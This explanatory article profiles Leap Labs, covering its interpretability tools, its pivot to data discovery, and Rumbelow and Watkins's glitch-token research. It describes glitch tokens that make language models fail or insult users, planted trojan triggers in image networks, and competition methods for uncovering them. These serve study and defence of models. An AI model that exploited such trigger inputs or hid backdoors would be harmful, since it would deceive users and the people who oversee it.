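# Leap Labs: Jessica Rumbelow's interpretability company

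## The founding of Leap Labs and its plan for safer AI

Leap Labs, formally Leap Laboratories, is a small London company that searches datasets for new scientific findings. Its tools come from interpretability, the study of what a trained AI model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Jessica Rumbelow, a machine-learning researcher, and Jugal Patel, who came from finance and operations, founded the company in 2023 to build an "interpretability engine" that would take in almost any AI model and return an explanation of it. They presented this as a commercial route to safer AI. The company's current product, the Discovery Engine, trains models on a customer's data and extracts the patterns those models have learned.

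### Two ways to study a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. A network may sort tissue images into cancerous and healthy very accurately, but its developers have only a long list of numbers to explain how it does so.

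Some researchers try to recover the rules by tracing what a model's internal parts respond to and how those parts combine to produce an output. This approach is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Rumbelow co-authored, sets out what the field has yet to solve. Researchers still disagree about how readable the parts are. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) covered a dispute in which Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that most single neurons are readable after all, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed.

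Rumbelow specialises in model-agnostic interpretability, which uses methods meant to work on models with different internal designs. A simple example is to cover one patch of a tissue image, run the network again and record how far the "cancer" score drops. Repeating this for every patch gives a map of which regions mattered. The procedure requires no knowledge of the network's layers, so it should still work on newer designs.

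A method that looks only at inputs and outputs cannot tell apart two networks that work quite differently but give the same outputs on every input anyone has tried. This is a real limitation for safety work, because a model that behaves well for a bad reason looks fine until someone finds the input that exposes it.

### From pathology to a company

Rumbelow was a research scientist at the University of St Andrews, where she applied deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to digital pathology while completing a PhD in model-agnostic interpretability, according to MATS's profile of its former trainee, *Jessica Rumbelow*. Leap Labs traces the idea for the company to 2019, when Rumbelow began to wonder what the pathology models had learned from their training data. Existing interpretability methods disappointed her, so she started to develop her own, and found that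 the models had sometimes learned things she didn't know. That finding anticipates the company's later business, but the company published this account after the fact, on a recruiting page that dates from May 2024 or earlier.

In autumn 2022 Rumbelow joined MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research under experienced mentors. There she and a fellow trainee, Matthew Watkins, found glitch tokens, fragments of text that make a language model behave strangely. Vice News covered the discovery. Rumbelow also shared first place at a 2022 workshop on safe and trustworthy AI for a poster on "Hierarchical Perturbation", a method from the model-agnostic work. According to the company, the interest in glitch tokens came just before Rumbelow received the money to start Leap Labs with Patel, who had already led two startups.

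The founders incorporated the company in the United States and opened an office in London. It has stayed small. Its recruiting page listed four teammates, and by June 2025 nine people gave Leap Laboratories as their affiliation on Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues' *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (2025). They included Robbie McCorkell, the founding engineer who became chief technology officer, and Zohreh Shams, the chief scientific officer.

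### Who paid for it

Leap Labs' first funding was philanthropic. A grant record, *Jessica Rumbelow*, describes seed funding for a new interpretability research organisation that would automate interpretability methods for many kinds of model and eventually support itself through commercial applications. The grant-makers therefore knew of the commercial plan from the start. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a further $230,000 for research on model-agnostic interpretability. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs Interpretability Research* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI and attributes the decision mainly to the advice of an outside technical adviser.

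Leap Labs then raised venture capital, and Speedinvest's *Leap Labs* is its entry on the job board that the venture capital firm runs for its network. The only figure for the investment comes from the data aggregator Extruct, whose *Leap Laboratories Analysis* lists a $3.0 million seed round led by Speedinvest. It gives the same amount as the total raised, which leaves out the grants. The amount may well be right, but Extruct is a weak source and no statement from Leap Labs or Speedinvest confirms it. Extruct dates the round to January 1, 2023, which is almost certainly wrong, because Leap Labs was still asking for investors in its launch post, published after the glitch-token posts of January and February 2023. The database may fill in January 1 when it has only a year.

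### How a business was supposed to make AI safer

In its launch post in early 2023, Leap Labs said the engine would take in a model, ideally with its training data, and return an explanation that people could read. The founders also wanted any method to give the same answer whatever random numbers it started from, and its settings to follow from theory, so that nobody could adjust them until the result looked sensible.

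The argument from there to safer AI has five steps:

1. Revenue pays for growth. A for-profit company can expand quickly, and in doing so it hires and trains people. The founders thought that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, was short of jobs nearly as much as it was short of researchers.
2. Public red-teaming slows down risky general-purpose systems. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Good interpretability tools make failures easier to find, and publishing them would show how fragile the most powerful systems are and strengthen the case for caution.
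3. The same tools speed up useful narrow systems. A model trained on one scientific dataset may have learned something that no scientist knows, and interpretability can get it out. The founders called this "an important side quest".
4. Regulation brings demand. They expected governments and companies to start auditing powerful models, if only for bias, and wanted those audits to rest on Leap's methods.
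5. Every leading AI lab ends up with a safety-focused interpretability system in its development process, and Leap supplies it.

Some of these steps conflict. Leap hoped to sign up the same labs whose products it would embarrass in public. An auditor that sells tools to the companies it audits also has a conflict of interest, and the post offered no way to manage either problem. Revenue would fund whatever customers wanted to buy, so the argument also depends on customers wanting safety tools.

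In the comments, one reader asked how the company would make money and whether the founders had considered making it a public benefit corporation, a legal form that protects a company's mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The reply addressed the first question, saying that Leap would probably either sell access to the engine through an API, with free or cheap access for selected researchers, or publish the code and charge for a hosted version. The question about legal form matters more in hindsight, because such a charter might have helped protect the safety aim when the business changed.

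Another reader worried that this kind of research could pass for safety work while making AI more capable. The company conceded the risk but expected it to be small. It argued that interpretability findings are mostly specific to one model, such as a bias that calls for more varied data, so fixing them does little for models in general. This is plausible for audits of single models, but less convincing for an engine whose selling point was that it worked on all models.

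The sharpest exchange was about the side quest. A commenter saw no reason to think that faster science was robustly good for safety, called the side quest possible "safety washing", and knew of hardly any case in which interpretability had produced useful knowledge about the world. The company answered that it meant only narrow models, and that a trained network can help people understand data too complex to read directly. It linked three examples, including DeepMind's work in pure mathematics. The commenter was mostly persuaded and was not worried about narrow systems themselves, but thought methods that start there and then spread might be a concern. Neither argued that the side quest would make general AI safer, but they agreed that it would probably do no harm.

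### The side quest becomes the business

Leap Labs changed how it described its mission between May and September 2024. In May, the mission on its recruiting page was still to use interpretability "to fully, and safely, unlock the promise of AI". By September, the company was advertising for researchers to help "accelerate scientific discovery from data", and its description of itself did not mention safety. The decision may be older than either page, since recruiting pages tend to lag behind what a company is doing.

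Rumbelow gave the reasons in her 2025 essay *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. For her, the real promise of AI had always been faster science. She argued that language models are an unreliable way to achieve that because they learn from a scientific literature full of results that don't replicate. Models trained directly on data avoid that problem. The essay's central example is a network that diagnoses cancer, and the question, as in 2019, is whether it has learned what a pathologist knows or something more. On this reading, Leap Labs returned to its founder's original interest, and the 2023 safety plan was a detour. The launch post partly supports this reading, since it already called interpretability the backbone of knowledge discovery with deep learning, but it also listed four other aims.

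Leap Labs chose its first markets for commercial reasons. In an entry for a startup contest at the AI Conference, online by September 2025, Patel named agricultural biology and materials science. Agricultural biology is a large market and a way into pharmaceuticals, which are harder to enter but produce similar data. Some companies, such as Bayer, work in both. In materials science, the company planned to start with energy. The company was then two years old, and Patel claimed it had made two novel discoveries, set up eleven scientific collaborations and begun negotiating its first industry pilot.

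In 2026 Leap Labs began selling data analysis to anyone with a spreadsheet. In a job advert online in February, it described a fully automated pipeline from raw tables to a report. Around April it listed the product under the name Disco in a public directory of tools for AI agents. That listing, Leap Laboratories' *Disco*, advertises "superhuman exploratory data analysis". By May, according to Project Awesome's *Disco*, analysis was free for users who let the company publish their data and results, and private use cost $49 a month for a researcher or $199 for a team. The most recent record of the company is its entry on Speedinvest's job board as of October 2026, which lists one to ten employees, describes the business as data exploration for science, and shows no open jobs on that board.

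### The plan against the record

Leap Labs created a handful of research jobs, but few of them look like the alignment jobs the founders had in mind. The 2026 advert mentions AI safety once, as one of several backgrounds a candidate might ideally have. The company has published no revenue figures, but at its subscription prices, about 390 researchers would have to subscribe for a full year to bring in as much as the single grant from Open Philanthropy. Industrial contracts, if the company has won any, could quickly change that calculation.

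The best case for public red-teaming is the glitch tokens, which Rumbelow and Watkins found before the company existed. They reported that by February 14, 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though strange behaviour persisted in another of its models. The public failure led to a repair, but there is no sign that it slowed anyone down. Rumbelow posts on a forum for AI safety researchers as jessica mary, and as of June 2026 her list of posts shows three since the launch: a tool for explaining language models' outputs, the essay on science, and a piece on how to find the features that a language model uses internally. None of them is a public attack on a powerful system. The newest shows that Rumbelow still works on language models, although the company's product no longer deals with them.

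Neither the contest entry nor the product page offers audits, which would help regulators understand other people's models. Leap Labs sells to people who want to understand their data.

Interpretability has caught on at the leading labs. Anthropic builds its own tools. Its May 2026 paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, introduced a method that turns a language model's internal activity into plain text. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI held talks in 2026 about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, a competitor of Leap Labs, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work there. Leap's founders were right that leading labs would want interpretability tools, but the methods these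 two labs have built or pursued read a model's internal parts, which is the approach Leap chose not to build on. Leap has named no leading lab as a customer.

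## How Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident. At MATS, in the winter before Leap Labs' launch, they were building a tool that searches for the input most likely to produce a chosen output from a language model. They came across the tokens while checking why the tool worked.

### Tokens and embeddings

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and gives the language model each token's number in that list instead of letters. OpenAI's models GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A space at the front makes a different token, so " It" is number 632 and "It" is number 1026.

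Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from the smallest units of text, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Any string common enough in the sample becomes a single token, even if it is meaningless.

The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token in every later calculation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The numbers can be treated as coordinates in a space of 768 dimensions, where tokens with related meanings tend to end up close together.

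### From prompt generation to odd tokens

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) presents their tool first and then the odd tokens. The user picks a target, such as the word " girl", and the program searches for the prompt after which the model gives that word the highest probability. It uses gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that trains a network, but changes the input instead of the weights. Researchers had already done this with image models. Text is harder because a token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted the embeddings, using penalties and corrections to keep each one close to the embedding of a real token.

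The resulting prompts show what the model associates with the target, but they are not normal sentences. Rumbelow and Watkins left readers to "lament the state of the internet" behind the prompts for " girl". They called the method model-agnostic and reliable, but it needs access to a model's embeddings, which OpenAI had not published for GPT-3. The post gives examples but no success rate.

The search works only because related tokens are near each other. To see how far this was true, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embeddings with k-means clustering. This algorithm places a number of centres, assigns each token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats until the groups settle. Many of the groups made sense. Rumbelow and Watkins then looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting a typical member of the group. Over many runs they kept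 getting the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which usually did not belong to the group.

They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, meaning those closest to zero. Their second guess, that the tokens lay near the centre of the whole vocabulary, held up well for GPT-J, an openly available model with the same tokens. In that model, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the centre, against an average distance of 1.003. A commenter pointed out that in spaces with many dimensions, a few central points are often near neighbours of almost everything else.

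The pattern does not hold for every model. According to Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), it also fits the smallest GPT-2, but in the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens tend to lie as far from the centre as possible. Even in the smallest GPT-2, four of the 20 tokens that the post lists as farthest from the centre, including "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy", are on the researchers' list of odd tokens. An unusual position is a reason to test a token but doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

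### Asking models to repeat a word

When web searches turned up nothing substantial about the strings, Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and ran them on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

The model often failed in ways that had nothing to do with the string. Some answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you." Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk." For " guiActiveUn" it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins had set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to 0. At that setting the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. They guessed that the model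 rated several continuations almost equally, and that tiny rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

To find more such tokens, they prompted the model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy out the remaining tokens in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused", such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completes to "physics". The division was not strict, since " Leilan", the name of a character in a mobile game, appears in both published lists.

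In their most useful experiment, Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models a few examples of a string copied correctly, then gave them a new string to copy. They used 85 strange tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Odd tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
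| GPT-2, largest | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The models could copy strings they had almost certainly never seen, because a tokenizer cuts nonsense into short, familiar tokens, but they failed on particular tokens. In Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, a reporter found the same contrast in ChatGPT, which repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but turned "TheNitromeFan" into "182".

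### What the strange answers mean

The published answers are a selection from many thousands, and the funniest or most sinister got the most attention. The researchers estimated that about 15% of the answers from davinci-instruct-beta contained " newcom", a dull fragment of "newcomer".

Some readers wondered whether the tokens exposed something hidden in the model. One commenter on the second post gave a later version of GPT-3 a list of the tokens, described it as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives, and asked for a translation. The model produced a speech by a "powerful being". Another commenter suggested trying the prompt with other strings. The first commenter removed the tokens altogether, and the model still produced "I am a sentient being", so the theme had come from the prompt. An insult in reply to "StreamerBot" is equally poor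 evidence of hostility, because a model that cannot use the key word in a request still has to output something.

A later reviewer of the first post on LessWrong, the forum where all three posts appeared, drew a more careful lesson, arguing that the tokens show how alien a model can seem on inputs unlike its training data, and that such behaviour is a central source of risk from AI. The tokens support the first claim. GPT-3 handled ordinary text so well that nobody using it normally would have suspected a gap, yet one word could make it fail a trivial task. But the tokens don't show a model reasoning badly about a situation it has understood, or pursuing an aim of its own, which are the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

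### A username and a missing education

Rumbelow and Watkins's main explanation for glitch tokens is that the vocabulary was built from different text than the model was trained on. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" shows how that could happen. SolidGoldMagikarp is a user of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time and had almost reached five million by early 2023. The blogger Simon Willison (2023) noted that one of the most active members, davidjl123, had 163,477 posts, and " davidjl" is a glitch token too. Watkins and Rumbelow's third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), traced several of the names to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a chart of its most prolific members.

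If OpenAI built the vocabulary on text that included such pages, the username would have appeared often enough for byte-pair encoding to make it a token. Rumbelow told Vice that OpenAI then probably trained the models on more carefully chosen text, with far less of this material. The embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" would have stayed close to its random starting values, so a prompt containing it would give the model input close to noise. Rumbelow added that this did not fully explain how strange the answers were. OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment, and the researchers could not see the training data.

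The LessWrong user Lao Mein later checked whether glitch tokens were rare in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Lao Mein's *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024) gives counts of 0 for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 29 for " petertodd", the username of a cryptocurrency developer. Lao Mein's *Glitch Token Catalog* lists others that are not rare. The extreme case is a full stop followed by an opening square bracket, which occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in Wikipedia references.

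Lao Mein therefore argued that what matters is how often a token carries information about the words around it. In this account, GPT-2 learns to ignore a token that carries no such information, but a request to repeat that token makes the whole answer depend on it. The direct evidence for this is thin, with only two printed completions for each version of one prompt. Lao Mein inserted a run of garbled characters into "Paris is the capital of" to see whether GPT-2 would ignore it. With the characters, one completion named France and the other referred to an unnamed Arab country. Without them, one named France and the other the European Union.

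The counts show that OpenAI did not remove all these strings from the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins wrote only that the tokens may have had "very little involvement in training". Most of the known glitch tokens are rare in OpenWebText, as their explanation predicts. However, OpenWebText only approximates GPT-2's training data, and the insults came from GPT-3. Rarity, including complete absence, remains the best general explanation, but a few of the tokens are common and need a different one.

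Byte-pair encoding can also produce glitch tokens when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. To build " practitioner", the algorithm first had to build " practition", which stayed in the vocabulary. The tokenizer almost always uses the longer token, so the shorter one rarely appears in the model's training data. Lao Mein found " practition" in only 13 files, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines.

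The best evidence that tokens themselves cause the failures came in October 2026. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, replacing each faulty token with a sequence of other tokens that spells exactly the same text. On average, 85% of the faulty tokens then passed tests they had failed before. The text and the models' weights stayed the same, so only the division into tokens can account for the change.

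### Reception and later tests

Rumbelow and Watkins published their first post on February 5, 2023, and by February 9 the popular science site IFLScience had covered it in Felton's *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find* (2023). LessWrong's page for the topic, Raemon and CronoDAS's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), lists the post at 683 points and its two sequels at 113 and 91. Others also noticed the most famous token, " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a Twitter thread from around February 2, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), users were already comparing how different models garbled it. Rumbelow and Watkins date their own find to mid-January and, unlike the Twitter users, searched for such tokens systematically.

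Watkins had told Vice that a patch would not address the underlying cause. Almost four months after OpenAI's apparent patch to ChatGPT, GPT-4 was still misreading " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL", according to Willison.

Other researchers then automated the search. In 2024, Land and Bartolo searched models' weights for suspicious tokens, then checked whether the models could repeat them. They called such tokens "under-trained" and kept "untrained" for those that clearly never occurred in training. The same year, Li and colleagues examined 182,517 tokens across seven models. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), their detection program, GlitchHunter, looks for dense clusters of unusual embeddings, much like those Rumbelow and Watkins had found by accident.

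Newer models also have glitch tokens. Willison (2025) pointed to examples in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Tang and colleagues cite reports of the problem in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In their own tests, 17% of the tokens in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, counted as faulty, as did 12% of those in Alibaba's much newer Qwen3.8. Rumbelow and Watkins's final list of 141 tokens was under 0.3% of the vocabulary they studied.

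The problem has not necessarily grown, because Tang and colleagues count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and a model can miscount the letters of a word that it otherwise uses correctly. But some of their cases would matter to a user. When asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, one model describes a game about building forts. That error is harder to notice than an insult because it looks like a normal reply.

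## The interpretability engine for image and language models

The founders had planned an engine for almost any model. In September 2023 Leap Labs released leap-ie, a Python package that worked only on image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed classes. Version 0.3.2, released in June 2024, had the same limit. It is the last version listed on the *leap-ie* page of piwheels, a Python package repository. In August 2024 the company published PIZZA, a separate tool for language models.

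### What the package returned

The user supplied a trained classifier, the names of its classes and an access key from Leap Labs, but no training data. According to the documentation, Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine*, the software returned:

- prototypes, images generated to get the highest possible score for a class;
- entanglements, which are other classes that share features with a prototype, as "cat" and "dog" share fur;
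- feature isolations, which mark the parts of a prototype, or of the user's own picture, that the model associates with a class.

The documentation's main example is a model that diagnoses cancer from biopsy slides. The model's prototype for "malignant" should show abnormal cells. If it shows a laboratory's markings instead, the model has learned a shortcut that could cause dangerous mistakes. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this if the test slides had the same markings.

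At its launch, Leap Labs wanted its methods to give consistent results and use settings justified by theory. It also wanted them to assume little about a model's design or type of data, because it was building for "next year's models".

### How prototype generation works

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, described the method behind the prototypes. It resembles the prompt generation that led to the glitch tokens, but it adjusts pixels instead of words:

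1. The program starts with random pixels and adjusts them until the network rates every class about equally likely, so that the starting image favours none of them.
2. It then uses gradient descent on the pixels to raise the score for the chosen class, say "goldfish". This score is the logit, the network's raw output before conversion to a probability.
3. It continues for 512 steps, randomly resizing, rotating and shifting the image along the way.

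At each step the program tries to reduce

L(x) = −h(x) + N(x)

where x is the image, h(x) is the logit for the chosen class, and N(x) is a penalty that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty and the random movements are there because a network will often give a very high score to an image that looks like static to a person. Static has large differences between neighbouring pixels, and it tends to stop working once the image moves.

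Even a recognisable picture might mislead. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had found that images made in this way could pass through a network quite differently from real photographs of the same class. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore compared activations, the numbers that the units inside a network produce in response to an image. For each class they averaged the activations of 100 photographs. If A is that average, P the activations for the prototype and I those for a single photograph, they wanted

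|A − P| ≤ |A − I|, summed over all layers

rank correlation(A, P) ≥ rank correlation(A, I), in every layer

The rank correlation compares the order of the units from least to most active, and equals 1 when the orders match. The prototype should be closer to the average photograph than a single photograph is. The test covered 11 classes on two well-known networks.

| | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
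| Layers where the prototype was closer to the average | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |
| Layers where its rank correlation was at least as high | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |
| Mean rank correlation, prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Mean rank correlation, photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean rank correlation, photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Neither network met the second condition, which had to hold at every layer, but on average the prototypes scored slightly better than real photographs. Beating photographs is easier than it sounds, because each one has its own background and pose, which pull it away from the average. The improvement over an older method is more impressive. In three examples, the older method's images scored between 0.22 and 0.33, while the new prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61.

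The comparison slightly favored Tagade and Rumbelow's method. They had tried 125 combinations of resizing, rotation and shifting and kept the one with the highest rank correlation, the same measure they then reported. Nobody had tuned the older method for it. However, they tuned on goldfish in ResNet-18 and tested on other classes, and the results on InceptionV1 were just as good, so tuning alone probably doesn't explain the results.

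They also used prototypes to predict mistakes. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while its prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had a much fainter face. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns less accurately on darker-skinned people, and would mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the picture included a face. The network recognised 72.5% of gowns on lighter-skinned people and 60% on darker-skinned people. Its accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one.

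The gown result is weak because Tagade and Rumbelow collected only 50 photographs for each group, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. The exact number is also unclear, since 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number. The mortarboard result is better evidence, although they gave no sample size for it. Adding a face raised the average probability of "academic gown" from 0.05 to 0.25, which is the confusion they had predicted.

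### An outside test with planted triggers

The best independent test of prototype generation was a competition to find trojans, which are hidden flaws deliberately planted in a network to make it give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. One trojan could make the network answer "cicada" when there was a fork in the picture. The organisers knew every trigger, so they could tell whether an explanation was right, which is rarely possible with a naturally occurring fault.

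Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, described the set-up and the entries. For each of 12 known trojans, entrants submitted ten images or captions meant to reveal the trigger. A hundred human judges then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. In a second challenge, the entrants themselves guessed the triggers of four secret trojans. The organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists the entries in this order:

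| Entry | Place with the judges | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2, a trained image generator | 1st, a new record | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD, images refined by a diffusion model | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs, a ranked list of concepts in words | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype generation, from Leap Labs | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE, an existing method | not entered | 1 of 4 |

Prototype generation came last with the judges, but Tagade and Rumbelow used it to identify three of the four secret triggers, the spoon, the carrot and the chair. They guessed "Christmas tree" for the fourth, a potted plant, which was the most reliable trigger and fooled the network 40% of the time. The chair worked only 17.6% of the time.

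The judged task did not favour their approach. The organisers had predicted in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that heavily constrained images would help, because people could recognise the triggers. Prototype generation constrains its images lightly, to avoid making them look more sensible than what the network has learned. Casper and colleagues thought this might make it good at showing uncommon features, which the competition did not measure. But the judges were doing much the same thing as the package's intended users, who wanted to look at a prototype and understand it.

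The reason Tagade and Rumbelow changed their method is more worrying. Pushing the logit as high as possible tended to bring out the strong, ordinary features of a class and hide subtler ones such as trojans, so they switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. They also added a reward for varied images of the same class, but ordinary features still dominated some results. They concluded that catching trojans reliably would probably take larger batches of images and careful tuning of the reward for variety, which might make the method hard to use at scale.

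They knew there were trojans to find. Someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know this, and so would have no reason to abandon the usual objective. A safety audit needs to catch rare, harmful features that appear alongside many ordinary ones, and the original method tended to hide them.

### The settings and the company's rules

The package also called for a kind of adjustment that the company's rules from the launch had excluded. Its documentation told users to experiment with the penalty on neighbouring pixels, because the right value "depends on your model architecture and is hard for us to predict". Users were to start at zero and raise it gradually, lowering it if the prototypes were blurry and raising it if they were noisy. Leap Labs compared this to focusing a microscope, but unlike someone looking at a real object through a microscope, a user adjusting a prototype has only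 their own idea of what the class should look like to guide them.

In an early release, Leap Labs suggested turning off the random movements for models trained on images such as brain scans, where the position of a feature carries information. The package skipped the first step of the published method, the balanced starting image, unless the user asked for it. Leap Labs recommended that step in its documentation to keep the starting image from biasing the prototypes, although it took longer.

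Later versions automatically chose one important setting, the size of each change to the pixels. The search through 125 combinations of settings was still trial and error, but it was a reasonable approach because it relied on a measurement rather than on which prototype looked best.

### PIZZA and the cost of asking a model many times

*PIZZA* (Rumbelow, 2024) announced a free, open-source library that estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to a language model's answer. A model's own explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not match the real cause, so the library instead removes or replaces parts of the prompt and runs the model again. It can then compare the probability of the original answer before and after the change, or use embeddings to compare the meanings of the two answers.

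The announcement's example is a puzzle that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to answer in one word what John thinks is in the box. PIZZA scored "apple" at 0.36 and each piece of "pencils" at only 0.09, so the label had little influence on the answer. Leap Labs described the instruction "Answer in 1 word" as more important than the actual contents of the box. That is true only if the scores of the instruction's four words are added together, since none of them alone scored as high as "apple". Changing the instruction did lead to a better answer, which is direct evidence that the instruction mattered, though only for this one prompt.

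The simplest way to get such scores is to remove each token in turn, which takes one call to the model per token. Hierarchical perturbation is a shortcut that Rumbelow had developed for images at St Andrews, where she published as Jessica Cooper. The method first blanks out large, overlapping regions of a picture (*Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021). It then divides only the regions whose effect was at least halfway between the smallest and largest seen so far, and repeats the process on the smaller regions.

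Suppose a prompt has 64 tokens and only one of them affects the answer. Testing each token separately takes 64 calls to the model. A simplified version of the shortcut removes each half of the prompt in turn, keeps the half whose removal changes the answer, and repeats the process on that half. It finds the token after six rounds of two calls each, or 12 calls. The real method uses overlapping chunks and needs somewhat more. If every token matters, nothing can be discarded, and the simplified version takes 126 calls. Leap Labs put the worst case for the real method at four calls per token or more.

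In Cooper and colleagues' tests on one standard image dataset, the method took 0.94 seconds per image, compared with 25.87 and 53.4 seconds for two rival methods. The brightest point on its maps fell on the right object 54.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% and 55.7% for the rivals. The method also has no random elements, so it meets the company's rule that results be consistent.

The shortcut can miss parts of the input that matter. Suppose each half of a prompt contains an instruction to reply in French. Removing either half leaves the other instruction in place, so the answer stays in French and both instructions look irrelevant. Testing tokens one at a time fails for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and noted that methods that hide many random parts of the input at once can avoid it.

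Halving can also miss tokens that testing each one separately would find. If two negations cancel out and sit in the same half, removing that half may leave the answer unchanged, so the program discards it. The threshold can hide moderate effects too. If removing one half lowers the answer's probability by 0.9 and removing the other lowers it by 0.3, the cutoff is 0.6, and the program doesn't search the second half.

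Leap Labs published no benchmark of PIZZA's accuracy, and pointed out that nobody knows the true scores to compare against. It hoped that unusual attribution patterns might reveal made-up answers, deception or messages hidden in ordinary text, but presented these as ideas for others to test. Other tools still use the basic approach. r-three's *AttriBoT*, another open-source library, also offers a hierarchical option to reduce the computation needed for attribution.

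### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

Leap Labs called all these methods "model-agnostic". The term can mean that a method works with any architecture (the arrangement of a model's layers). It can also mean, more strictly, that a method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on models available only through a company's website or API. Cooper and colleagues used the stricter meaning.

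Prototype generation meets only the first. It doesn't depend on a particular arrangement of layers, although Tagade and Rumbelow tested it on just two networks, both convolutional, a common design for images. But the program has to work backwards through the network's weights to calculate how each pixel affects the score, so the user must have the model itself.

Hierarchical perturbation meets both, as long as the model returns a score and neighbouring parts of the input are related. PIZZA also meets both, with some loss of accuracy. For closed models, Leap Labs used GPT-2's tokenizer and embeddings as stand-ins and warned that this might hide important details. Closed models remained a problem. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) described methods like PIZZA's as costly, and as noisy when they depend on regenerated text. Its method uses a small open model to calculate the scores for a closed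 model's answer. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the scores partly reflect how the small model works.

An outside auditor can use PIZZA to examine a closed model one answer at a time. Prototype generation can show the auditor what a model has learned about a whole class, but it requires the model's weights.

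## The Discovery Engine and the evidence for its findings

Leap Labs trains a new model for each dataset, so the Discovery Engine does not need access to anyone else's model. The company says these models find patterns that people miss, because scientists usually test only the ideas they have thought of. A table with 30 columns contains 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, and each column can be split at many values, so nobody checks more than a small part of the possibilities by hand.

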